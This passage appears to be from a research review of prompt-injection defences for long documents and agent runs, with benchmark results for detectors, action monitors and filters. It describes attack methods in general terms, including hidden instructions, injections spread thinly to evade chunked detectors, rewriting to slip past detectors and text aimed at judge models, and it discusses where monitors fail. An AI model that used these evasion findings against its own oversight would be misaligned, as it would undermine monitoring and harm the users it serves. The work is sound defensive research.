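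The ranges cover the four tasks. PIShield, which looks for signs of an injection in a language model's internal activity, raised no false alarms and missed only 13 per cent of the attacks on code, but it missed 85 per cent of those on email. Attention Tracker had the most even balance of errors, but it still flagged between a quarter and nearly half of the clean documents. The pattern was much the same on the real documents.

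Prompt Guard 2's results on short texts carry over poorly to long documents. Liu measured a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent for the larger version of the detector on short extracts. At that rate, about 2 per cent of clean 10,000-token papers would contain a flagged piece, but Liu and colleagues measured 75 per cent for synthetic papers. Small errors adding up over many pieces can't explain such a large gap, so the detector probably handles long documents differently from the short texts it was trained on.

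Splitting the documents changed the kinds of errors the detectors made but did not eliminate errors. Liu and colleagues ran each detector on every piece and flagged the document if any piece looked suspicious. Smaller pieces led to fewer misses but more false alarms than larger ones.

These results also help to explain PromptLocate's failures. In LongPIBench, PromptLocate relies on DataSentinel to decide whether a document contains an injection. DataSentinel missed none of the attacked synthetic papers, yet 56 per cent of those attacks still succeeded. PromptLocate must therefore have failed to find the injected passage or to remove all of it.

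### When depth or surrounding text weakens an attack

Some experiments with agents seem to contradict LongPIBench. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether an injection succeeds less often when it arrives later in an agent's run. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, for 20 office tasks such as finding and summarising a financial report. Rashidi put the injection in the output of one of the first five tool calls and ran each task once per position. The injection's success rate fell from 60 per cent at the first call to zero at the fourth and fifth.

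| Tool call carrying the injection | Successful attacks, of 20 trials | Trials in which the agent met the injection | Success rate among those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (60%) | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Most of the fall happened because the agent finished before it reached the injection. Every task had a planned sequence of only three tools, and the agent often needed just one or two of them. It reached an injection at the fifth call in only one trial. Among the agents that reached the injection, the success rate also seems to decline, but samples of seven and four trials are too small to confirm this. One of the two successes at the third position came from an agent that called the third tool first.

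Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool output, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks were in that output. That would be a poor rule for an agent that has to open dozens of pages. The experiment also included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, which never followed an injection. When the injection was in the first output, Haiku called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials, so the injection can't have reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the injection.

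In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence that surrounding text can protect a model. They ran agents in a sandbox with working tools and simulated inboxes, websites and bank accounts. In 181 tasks, a harmless request led the agent to content containing an injection. The injection appeared either within normal material for the task, as if the attacker had added text to a genuine web page, or by itself, as if the attacker had replaced the whole page.

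The experiment covered twelve models and three styles of injection. Unsafe outcomes were more common without the normal material surrounding the injection in 35 of the 36 comparisons, and equally common in the other. For the most effective style, which presents the injection as important, the average rate of unsafe outcomes was 17.5 per cent with the surrounding material and 26.5 per cent without it. Without that material, the rate rose from 4.4 to 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from zero to 6.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

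The surrounding text also made the attack harder for agents to notice. Li and colleagues had another model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had recognised the danger. With the same style of injection, agents recognised it in 22 per cent of runs on average when it was surrounded by normal material, and in 48 per cent when it stood alone. More context thus made an injection less likely to work but also harder to notice, which is a problem for any defence that has to detect the attack.

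AgentCanary compared injections with and without surrounding text, while LongPIBench varied the amount of surrounding text. An agent that opens a page containing only an injection finds nothing there for the user's task, so it has little to act on except the injection. A few paragraphs of normal content might be enough to remove that effect, and thousands more might make no further difference or start to weaken the model's resistance. *Divide and Inject* (2026) found an uneven effect of this kind, with an attack on agents working better with 8,000 tokens of filler than with 2,000, 4,000 or 16,000.

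### Steps in a run and tokens in a document

Rashidi counted tool calls, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the amount of text. The number of calls and the amount of text can vary independently. Five calendar lookups might add a few hundred tokens to the context window, while a single call that opens a long report might add 100,000.

The number of steps an agent takes and the length of a model's context affect an attack in different ways. An injection in a later step works only if the agent gets that far, and by then the agent may have done most of what the user wanted. When a model receives a long document all at once, the injection is always in its context window, so the attack depends on how the model treats the injection among the rest of the text. A long agent run has both many steps and a long context. The agent may also save an injected instruction in its notes and act on it much later.

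Longer runs can make defence harder, even though late injections often go unread. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence for agents and tests it on runs of 3, 6, 12 and 24 steps, with 24 attacked runs at each length. The attacks included delayed instructions and instructions spread over several sources. The defence stopped 85 of 96 attacks overall, but it was less effective on longer runs, where the evidence of an attack had to survive more steps. Rashidi's experiments could not have shown this decline because the agents rarely made more than three calls.

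### Why long inputs weaken defences, and how far the tests reach

Nobody has identified the mechanism behind the LongPIBench results. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large amount of other text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that the positions of the user's instruction and the injection may change how much influence each has. These explanations could both be true, but the researchers did not look inside the models to test them.

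*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own safety rules. A defensive instruction in the prompt protected the model less as the researchers added padding, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Defences that adjusted the model's internal activity at every token kept working at all the lengths tested. These results fit the idea that an instruction loses influence in a long input, but they don't fully explain what happened to Meta SecAlign, whose protection lies in the weights and so also applies at every token. The weak point may be the marker showing where the untrusted data begin, because in a full paper it may be thousands of tokens away from the injection.

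The evidence on defences also comes mainly from one small model. Liu and colleagues tested defences only with models of about 8B parameters, and they warn that their results for Meta SecAlign 8B may not hold for the 70B version. LongPIBench's documents are short by current standards. In LC-Inj-SQuAD, a set of matched short and long cases in *MINE* (2026), the long versions average only 4,032 words.

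No controlled test of prompt injection above 100,000 tokens appears to have been published by early December 2026, though developers may have run their own. The closest is *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which padded agents' inputs to up to 200,000 tokens but measured how often they refused and how well they did tasks, rather than their resistance to prompt injection. Grok 4 Fast, an xAI model with a stated limit of two million tokens, became much worse at harmless and harmful tasks between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model, refused more often once the padding passed 50,000 tokens.

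Those models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may perform better on long inputs. But a model that performs poorly at a million tokens may fail to follow an attacker's instructions for the same reason that it fails to follow the user's. A low attack success rate at that length would be reassuring only if the model could still complete the user's tasks.

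## Tests of detectors and monitors that see only part of the input

Small detectors can't process a long document all at once, so developers have to choose which part of the text each call covers. Developers of action monitors have to make a similar choice, because the record of an agent's run can grow just as long.

### How a small detector handles a long input

Prompt Guard 2 reads up to 512 tokens at a time, a little over a page, and scores the text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be malicious. The software flags the text if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

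The simplest way to handle an input longer than a detector's limit is to truncate it, keeping the beginning and discarding the rest. With a 512-token limit, a detector would read about 5 per cent of a 10,000-token conference paper. Liu ran fifteen detectors as their documentation describes, which for eleven of them meant truncating the input at between 512 and 2,048 tokens.

If developers split the input instead, as Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends, the conference paper becomes 20 pieces, and the detector scores each one without information about the others. A 40-token injection at a random position has about an 8 per cent chance of being split between two pieces.

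Overlapping pieces reduce that risk. Sheltron, a detector for text that reaches agents, reads 1,024 tokens at a time and starts each window 768 tokens after the previous one. Consecutive windows therefore share 256 tokens, so any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one window. The detector has to process about a third more text than it would without the overlap.

The software must then turn many scores into one decision. Liu took the highest score for both Prompt Guard and Sheltron. An average would hide most attacks. If one piece of the paper scores 0.99 and the other 19 score 0.01, the average is only 0.06. The highest score stays at 0.99 however long the paper is, but using it means that one false alarm flags the whole input.

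hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives the time per 512-token piece on an A100 processor as 92.4 milliseconds for the larger version and 19.3 for the smaller. Processed one after another, the pieces of a million-token input would take about three minutes or 38 seconds. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but not the total work.

*Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions spread thinly over a long input can get past detectors that check one piece at a time.

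### Known-answer detection

DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate relies on, uses known-answer detection. It gives a separate language model a simple instruction with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code, followed by the text under inspection. If the reply contains the code, DataSentinel treats the text as clean. If not, it treats the text as containing another instruction that the model followed.

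This method tests for the effect of an injection instead of suspicious wording. It works only if injections easily divert the separate model, whereas developers want the protected model to resist them. According to Liu, DataSentinel's model was trained in a minimax game against adaptive attacks. Such training alternates between finding injections that the detector misses and adjusting the model to catch them.

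In a long input, a small model that has read thousands of tokens since the instruction may fail to repeat the code even without an attack. The software can't distinguish that failure from an attack. This may be why known-answer detection flagged every clean document in LongPIBench and DataSentinel flagged more than half. Splitting the text would keep each test short, but every piece would need its own call to a language model.

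### Harmless wording in an ordinary document

A detector can read the piece that contains the injection and still miss it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on instructions with harmful wording and on instructions that used harmless words to divert a model from its task. Biswas scored each instruction alone and then inside ordinary documents. The table gives the average scores.

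| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to the model is more suspicious inside someone else's document than on its own, so a good detector should score it higher there. The score rose in only one of the six comparisons, from 0.001 to 0.005.

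Prompt Guard 2 gives low scores to harmless wording partly by design. According to its model card, the detector targets only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found that aim too broad to be useful.

Placing an instruction in a document also makes the input longer, so Biswas ran a control to separate the two effects, surrounding the harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent document text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2's average score was 0.600 with padding and 0.007 with coherent text, so the coherence of the surrounding text lowered the score, not the added length. Prompt Guard 2's score stayed near zero throughout.

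Six hundred characters is about 150 tokens, and the longest injected document in the main tests had 206 tokens, so the control is weak evidence about inputs of thousands of tokens. But a long document is mostly coherent text, and a 512-token piece of one would surround an injection with more coherent text than Biswas used. That fits the LongPIBench result that smaller pieces led to fewer misses.

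Changing the threshold didn't make these detectors reliable. Biswas first set each detector to flag 1 per cent of harmless stand-alone prompts, which put the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. Even at these low settings, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69 per cent of the injections that diverted the task, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97 per cent. ProtectAI v2 also flagged 40 per cent of clean documents. Raising the thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1 per cent of clean documents increased the misses to between 96 and 100 per cent.

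Biswas emphasises that the detectors were almost fully confident when they missed attacks. Much of this follows from the low thresholds, since an attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 must score below 0.004. But missed attacks scored between about 0.001 and 0.007 on average, well under most of the thresholds, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would let most of them through.

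The missed injections were also no weaker than those the detectors caught. On two small Qwen models, injections that got past ProtectAI v2 or the larger Prompt Guard 2 worked 38 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for the detected ones.

Biswas then used a program that rewrote injections and kept the versions the detector scored lowest. Rewriting raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59 to 99 per cent but weakened the injections. Only 15 per cent of the rewritten injections both passed the detector and worked on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 23 per cent of the unmodified injections in the earlier test. Rewriting every injection would therefore not have helped this attacker.

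A general language model used as a judge separated attacked documents from clean ones better than the three detectors did. For injections that diverted the task, it scored 0.91, against 0.42 to 0.63 for the detectors, where 0.5 is guessing. At the threshold carried over from stand-alone prompts, it still missed about 80 per cent of these injections, though a better threshold could probably catch many of them. The judge can also be attacked, because it too follows instructions. When Biswas added text addressed to the judge, the share of attacks it missed in a mixed set rose from 71 to 81 per cent.

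### Detectors on unfamiliar inputs

Liu asked whether a detector that does well on one benchmark does well on another. Liu obtained realistic tool outputs by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench (a set of simulated customer-service tasks), with and without injections. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of injections that six of the detectors caught, with thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of clean items in each benchmark.

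| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard's training data explains its result on BIPIA, because it included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test appeared there, but the documents and the way of inserting attacks were similar. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, in the form of short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the injections using those 53 instructions and 55.8 per cent of the injections using the other nine, so training on the instructions did not help when the text around them was new.

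Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of agent tasks, had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources most likely to contain them. The form of the training inputs therefore seems to matter more than whether they include a particular attack.

A detector's false positive rate can also depend on how the text is labelled. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and its false positive rate on τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent when they were labelled as tool results instead of "other".

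Liu's findings suggest another problem with splitting long documents, although Liu did not vary the length of the inputs. A piece from the middle of a paper, with no title or introduction, may look unlike anything in a detector's training data. This could help explain Prompt Guard 2's many false alarms on the papers in LongPIBench, and training on such pieces might reduce them. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender have a more basic limitation, because in Liu's set-up they read only the first 2,048 tokens. Liu used only static attacks and expects lower detection rates against attackers who adapt.

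### What action monitors read

At a minimum, an action monitor reads the user's request and the proposed action. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this would not be enough. An agent handling refunds read a false claim that an earlier refund had never arrived. It checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, accepted the claim, and paid out another $3,612.59. Refunds were part of the agent's job, so a monitor that read only the request and the proposed payment would have had little basis for blocking it.

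Their own monitor reads the task, every message, tool call and tool output so far, and the pending action. It breaks the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and what led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action only if it finds that a source open to attackers had an unjustified effect on it, not merely because the action depends on outside data. Ordinary code checks that the passages the monitor cites exist.

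Liu, Han and colleagues tested the monitor on 479 pairs of attacked and clean runs by Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model, it blocked 86 per cent of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6 to 8 per cent of other actions. ARGUS, an earlier monitor, blocked 44 to 47 per cent and wrongly blocked 16 to 33 per cent.

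Wrong blocks accumulate over repeated checks, as false alarms do over pieces of a document. If each check has a 6 per cent chance of a wrong block and errors are independent, an agent has a 17 per cent chance of at least one wrong block in three checks and a 71 per cent chance in 20. The test also assumed that attackers can't target the monitor itself, but adaptive tests of web-agent monitors let them do so.

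LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security software for agents, combines Prompt Guard 2 with a monitor called AlignmentCheck. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, it compares the entire record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, with the user's objective. DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the monitor detected 83 per cent of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent.

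LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 per cent to 1.7 per cent. One of its components, Prompt Guard 2, reduced it to 7.5 per cent alone, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026). AlignmentCheck probably accounts for most of the remaining improvement, because the third component only checks generated code for security flaws. Meta uses the system in production, although *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the alignment checks as still experimental.

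### The cost of reading the whole run

A monitor that rereads the whole record before every action becomes expensive as runs lengthen. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the monitor reads 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. The next table compares its cost with that of a monitor that reads only the latest five steps, at Haiku 5.5's lowest price of $0.10 per million tokens.

| Steps in the run | Final length of the record | Tokens read, whole record each time | Tokens read, latest five steps |
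|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 ($0.01) | 80,000 ($0.01) |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million ($1.01) | 980,000 ($0.10) |
| 500 | 1 million | 250.5 million ($25.05) | 5 million ($0.50) |

Developers can reduce the computation needed for monitoring by checking fewer actions. Liu, Han and colleagues check only messages and tool calls that could affect something outside the agent, make a lasting change or deliver a result. Their 958 runs contained 3,112 such actions, or just over three per run. Software can also store the model's calculations for the earlier part of the record, so rereading that part takes less computation.

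*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that, before each tool call, has the agent's model decide again using versions of the tool outputs with less power to direct the agent. If the second decision doesn't include a similar call, the monitor blocks the original. At each step, the monitor alters only the newest tool output and reuses the stored altered versions of earlier ones. But the model still has to make an extra decision for each proposed tool call, with a long history in its context.

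Reading only part of the history may also make injections easier to detect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActGuard* that irrelevant text in a full history dilutes an injection, and *TRACE* (2026) describes the difficulty of picking out rare warning signs in long, noisy runs. ActGuard splits earlier tool outputs into small chunks and retrieves the five most relevant to the proposed action. A second model checks those chunks and their neighbours, and the software masks any that it confirms as malicious before the agent tries again.

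Wang and colleagues report that this method kept attack success low without much loss of utility on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer runs. The search can still fail if the retrieved chunks don't include the responsible passage. The second model also receives the earlier tool outputs, so its input still grows as the run gets longer.

### Detection by length of run

Few published results show how well monitors detect injections at different run lengths. AgentSentry became less effective on longer runs, but its test was small. The closest larger test, *StepShield* (2026), covers harmful behaviour that starts with the agent rather than with an injection. It measures early intervention, which is how often a detector flags the behaviour soon after it starts.

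A language model acting as judge had an early intervention rate of 71 per cent on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 59 per cent on runs of 9 to 14, and 47 per cent on runs of 15 to 20. Three other detectors also did worse on longer runs. The researchers then varied how much of the run the judge read.

| Steps the judge read | Early intervention rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 52% | 510 ms |
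| Current and 3 preceding | 56% | 620 ms |
| Current and 5 preceding | 59% | 710 ms |
| Current and all preceding | 55% | 850 ms |

The monitor worked slightly better, and ran faster, when it read five earlier steps instead of all of them. The differences are small, and no run had more than 20 steps, so five is not a general rule. A monitor with that limit would also not see any injection that the agent read six or more steps before acting on it.

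Run length also affects the agent. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded most often in tasks of about six steps. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 100 per cent at two steps to 23.6 per cent above ten. A test of monitors on long runs should therefore count only attacks that the agent acted on. Otherwise, the monitor may get credit for stopping attacks that the agent simply failed to carry out.

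Delayed attacks are hard to detect even in short runs. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 artificial agent runs and labelled every step. A simple classifier that used features such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords caught 88 per cent of attacks in which every step after the injection served the attacker, but only 23 per cent of those in which the agent continued with the user's task before acting on the injection.

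The same researchers' *DriftNet* (2026) describes a small detector that reads the whole sequence of steps. On tasks it had not trained on, it caught 93 per cent of the delayed attacks, compared with 17 per cent for a retrained version of the simple classifier. It raised 14 false alarms across all 947 runs without a successful attack. These results may not carry over to real agents, because one model generated all the runs, and a lookup based on names and organisations could classify 86 per cent of them correctly.

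The runs also had only 3 to 11 steps. DriftNet condenses each step's text into 768 numbers, regardless of its length. That may be enough for a short tool result, but if the tool returned a 100,000-token report, an injected sentence could barely change those numbers.

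## Tests of filters built for long documents

When a detector flags a 900-page document, the developer can reject the whole document or risk letting an injection through. A filter lets the developer remove part of the document and keep the rest. Researchers have recently built filters for long inputs. Most look for the injection and remove it, but one looks for the text the user needs and discards everything else.

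### Removing the text a model obeys

To find injections, the filter in *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the untrusted text to Llama 3.1 8B and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. If there is an injection, the model starts to follow it, and its attention concentrates on the injected tokens. The filter deletes those tokens before the main model receives the text.

The filter needs only one token of output from Llama. It records how much weight each attention head gives to every input token when producing that output. For each input token, it averages the weights over the heads in each layer and uses the highest layer average as the token's score. Taking the highest average keeps many uninformative layers from obscuring an informative one. The score of token k is the maximum over layers l of (1/H) Σ a(k, l, h), where a(k, l, h) is the weight token k receives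 from head h in layer l, and the sum runs over the H heads in that layer.

An injection is usually a run of consecutive tokens, so the filter smooths the scores over nine neighbouring tokens and merges peaks less than ten tokens apart. It deletes the highest-scoring run if its top score exceeds 0.01. It makes up to five passes, in case the attacker planted several injections. Suppose the tokens of the hidden sentence in a conference paper score about 0.03 and all the others score below 0.001. The filter would delete the sentence on the first pass, find nothing on the second and stop.

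Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. They used 100 inputs per task and put the injection at a random position. A static attack that combines several published tricks succeeded 27 to 97 per cent of the time against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the task, and at most 1 per cent with PISanitizer. An attack that used the main model's weights to search for effective wording succeeded 82 to 100 per cent of the time with no defence, 85 to 100 per cent against Meta SecAlign and at most 2 per cent with PISanitizer.

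The search attack did badly because a more compelling injection also draws more attention from the model doing the filtering. That model can be different from the main model, so developers can use the filter with models whose weights they can't see. With GPT-5 as the main model, the filter cut the static attack's success rate on code completion from 68 per cent to zero.

The results hardly changed with length. Attacks got past the filter 1 per cent of the time on inputs of up to 4,000 words, 2 per cent between 4,000 and 8,000 words, and 1 per cent above 8,000, compared with 66 or 67 per cent without a defence. The three groups contain different questions, not longer versions of the same ones, which weakens the evidence that length makes little difference. All the figures for the shortest group also match the main results for the same task, which should cover a mixture of lengths, so that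 row may have been copied by mistake.

The fixed threshold of 0.01 could become a problem on much longer inputs, since softmax weights shrink as tokens are added. In a toy attention head where the important token has a score advantage of 5, its weight falls below 0.01 at about 14,700 tokens. Real injections may have a larger advantage, and the tests on inputs above 8,000 words showed no problems. Llama 3.1 8B also accepts only 128,000 tokens, so developers would have to split a million-token input or use another model.

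The filter took about 1.8 seconds per input on an H100 processor. On average, 80 per cent of the tokens it deleted from attacked inputs belonged to the injection, and it deleted fewer than one token from each clean input.

Geng and colleagues designed six attacks against their own filter, and the best of them succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Two of the six ran 500 rounds of automatic search, with access to the filtering model, for injections that would draw little of that model's attention. One of these also had to find injections that the main model would follow, and the two aims conflicted. These results are encouraging, but outsiders will usually attack a defence more persistently than the people who built it.

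### Searching for contaminated segments

PromptLocate (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was designed to find exactly which words an attacker had added, both to recover the clean text and to help investigators trace the attacker. It let through many of the attacks on LongPIBench's long documents.

The software first splits each sentence into segments wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning, as measured by the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them. It then applies a version of the detector DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues retrained on fragments of text. It looks for the shortest opening stretch of text that the detector flags and marks the last segment of that stretch as contaminated.

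Suppose a text has eight segments and the injection is in the sixth. The detector finds segments 1 to 4 clean, flags 1 to 6, and finds 1 to 5 clean, so the sixth must contain the injection. This method, called binary search, needs about ten checks for 1,000 segments. The software removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector accepts the remaining text.

Some injections also contain material for the model to work on, such as a sentence to classify, which a detector may miss. To find it, the software examines candidate segments after each marked instruction. It uses GPT-2, a small and very old language model, to calculate log P(rest | earlier text) − log P(rest | earlier text and candidate), where P is GPT-2's probability for the remaining text. A positive result means that the candidate segments make the rest of the document less likely, which suggests that they don't belong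 there.

Searching over groups of segments helps against an attack split into parts. Jia and colleagues took ten reviews for each of 30 products and spread one injection over three consecutive reviews. When the retrained detector checked each review separately, it missed 32 per cent of the contaminated reviews and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the clean ones. The full method missed 2 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent. The parts were adjacent and the texts were short, so this doesn't show that the method would connect passages hundreds of pages apart.

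PromptLocate also did well on other short inputs. In the four AgentDojo environments, attacks succeeded 23 to 92 per cent of the time before PromptLocate removed the injections and at most 6 per cent of the time afterwards. Eight attacks designed to confuse its search had little effect, but Jia and colleagues assumed that a detector had already flagged the text. They acknowledge that an attacker who evades the detector also evades PromptLocate.

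When Geng and colleagues ran PromptLocate on the LongBench tasks, the long inputs exposed a different weakness. The next table gives each task's score on clean inputs, followed by the success rate of the static attack. The scores run from 0 to 1 but use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | No defence | PISanitizer | PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.32, 92% | 0.32, 0% | 0.09, 0% |
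| Questions across several documents | 0.59, 66% | 0.59, 1% | 0.46, 5% |
| Summary of a government report | 0.34, 97% | 0.34, 0% | 0.29, 0% |
| Summary of several news stories | 0.28, 91% | 0.28, 0% | 0.23, 0% |
| Next line of a program | 0.42, 73% | 0.42, 0% | 0.24, 0% |
| Finding the paragraph a summary describes | 1.00, 27% | 1.00, 1% | 0.27, 3% |

PromptLocate stopped nearly all the attacks but damaged much of the text. On the last task, with no attack, the model found the right paragraph every time without a defence but only 27 per cent of the time behind PromptLocate. DataSentinel flagged every clean input in these tests, and Geng and colleagues attribute the damage to PromptLocate then deleting harmless text. The stopping rule probably makes this worse. If the detector flags clean text merely because it is long, PromptLocate will keep deleting segments until the remaining text is short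 enough to pass.

PromptLocate was also slow. In the original tests, on a cheaper processor, it took about 10 seconds for 76 words and 22 seconds for 356. Each LongBench input took an average of 634 to 761 seconds, including the main model's answer, compared with 10 or 11 seconds without a defence. Binary search limits the checks needed for each contaminated segment, but it can't save much time if PromptLocate marks hundreds of segments.

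### Web pages

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of web pages to decide where to look for injected prompts. It extracts the kinds of elements that attackers have used before, such as forms, comments and pop-ups, and GPT-4o then judges whether each one fits the rest of the page. Removing menus, scripts and other irrelevant material before this check cut the number of tokens elevenfold on one set of pages without increasing errors.

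The system correctly classified 99.1 per cent of about 5,000 attacked and clean pages. When GPT-4o saw only the extracted parts, without the surrounding page, the share of attacked pages it missed in one set rose from 1 to 50 per cent, and the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged in another set rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

Wang and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which a program had 20 rounds to improve its injections. WebSentinel missed 2 per cent of the revised injections, compared with 0.7 per cent of the originals. Many of its extraction rules match the code of particular sites, such as Reddit and GitLab, so an injection in a part of a page that the rules don't cover might never reach the checking step.

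### Keeping only what is relevant

*MINE*, a paper by researchers at Qualcomm, describes a filter of the same name that keeps the parts of a document relevant to the user's question and discards the rest. The filter does not try to recognise attacks. It relies on the assumption that an injection is usually about something other than the user's question.

The software splits the document into sentences and joins very short ones, so that each span has at least 50 characters. Another program turns the question and every span into vectors, lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. MINE then looks for the set of spans that maximises

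−½ log(1 − c²) − 0.4V.

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the question and the average direction of the chosen spans. The first term estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It grows as the spans get closer to the question. V is the average squared distance between the spans and their average direction, so the second term penalises sets of spans that are barely related to each other.

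In an invented example, the conference asks how many people took part in a study. Span A gives the number, and its arrow points 30 degrees away from the question's arrow. Span B describes how the researchers recruited participants, and its arrow is 40 degrees away. The third span is the hidden request for a high rating, and its arrow is 90 degrees away. All the arrows lie in one plane, with the three spans on the same side of the question, and MINE has to keep two spans.

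| Spans kept | Relevance | Spread (V) | Relevance − 0.4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.556 | 0.008 | 0.553 |
| A and the injection | 0.144 | 0.268 | 0.037 |
| B and the injection | 0.098 | 0.187 | 0.023 |

A and B are the best pair by a wide margin. But if the injection pointed 35 degrees from the question, the best pair would be A and the injection, with a value of 0.620. MINE can exclude only injections that look less useful than the genuine evidence.

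A real document has far too many possible sets of spans to compare. MINE therefore starts by giving every span an equal weight, adjusts all the weights in 20 small steps that increase the objective, and keeps the spans with the highest weights. It keeps 5 spans from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. In a test on short texts with Llama 3.2 3B, the penalty for spread cut the success rate of static attacks from 12 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

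### The same questions at two lengths

The Qualcomm researchers tested MINE on LC-Inj-SQuAD, their set of 694 questions that each come with a short and a long text. To build it, they started with 900 questions about short encyclopedia passages. For each question, GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence containing the answer and checked that the sentence alone answered the question. It then expanded the text before and after that sentence without repeating the answer. The long texts average about 4,900 tokens.

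Both versions use the same question and key sentence, so harder questions can't explain a difference in results. Most benchmarks for long inputs don't allow this comparison. The next table gives success rates on the short and then the long version, averaged over five static attacks.

| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 87% | 70% / 76% | 76% / 73% |
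| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 90% / 85% | 43% / 81% | 71% / 71% |
| Warning about malicious content | 86% / 87% | 51% / 80% | 65% / 59% |
| Spotlighting | 74% / 62% | 57% / 58% | 61% / 52% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 62% / 52% | 29% / 25% | 33% / 28% |
| RAGDefender | 83% / 87% | 52% / 81% | 69% / 66% |
| MELON | 46% / 21% | 14% / 11% | 16% / 12% |
| MINE | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

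MINE stopped nearly all the attacks at both lengths, and answer accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on the longer texts. RAGDefender, which groups passages by their similarity to each other and ignores the question, did much worse on the longer texts with Llama 70B. The reminder and the warning also did much worse, and the Qualcomm researchers suggest that extra text dilutes such instructions.

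That explanation doesn't fit the other two models, on which the same three defences changed by no more than about five points. Prompt Sandwiching worked slightly better on the long texts with all three models, possibly because the repeated request stays close to the answer however long the document is. Extra length therefore doesn't weaken every defence, and its effect can vary between models.

A system with a low attack success rate can also be of little use. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden and treats similar behaviour in both runs as a sign of an injection. With Llama 70B, it kept the success rate of attacks on the long texts to 11 per cent, but only 23 per cent of the answers were correct, fewer than without a defence.

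### An attacker who knows the filter

The Qualcomm researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of MINE and its settings. This attacker placed two injections in each document, both designed to look relevant. The researchers ran the attack on Llama 70B at both lengths, so this is one of the few experiments to test an adaptive attack at more than one length.

| Defence | Attack success, short | Attack success, long | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long |
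|---|---|---|---|---|
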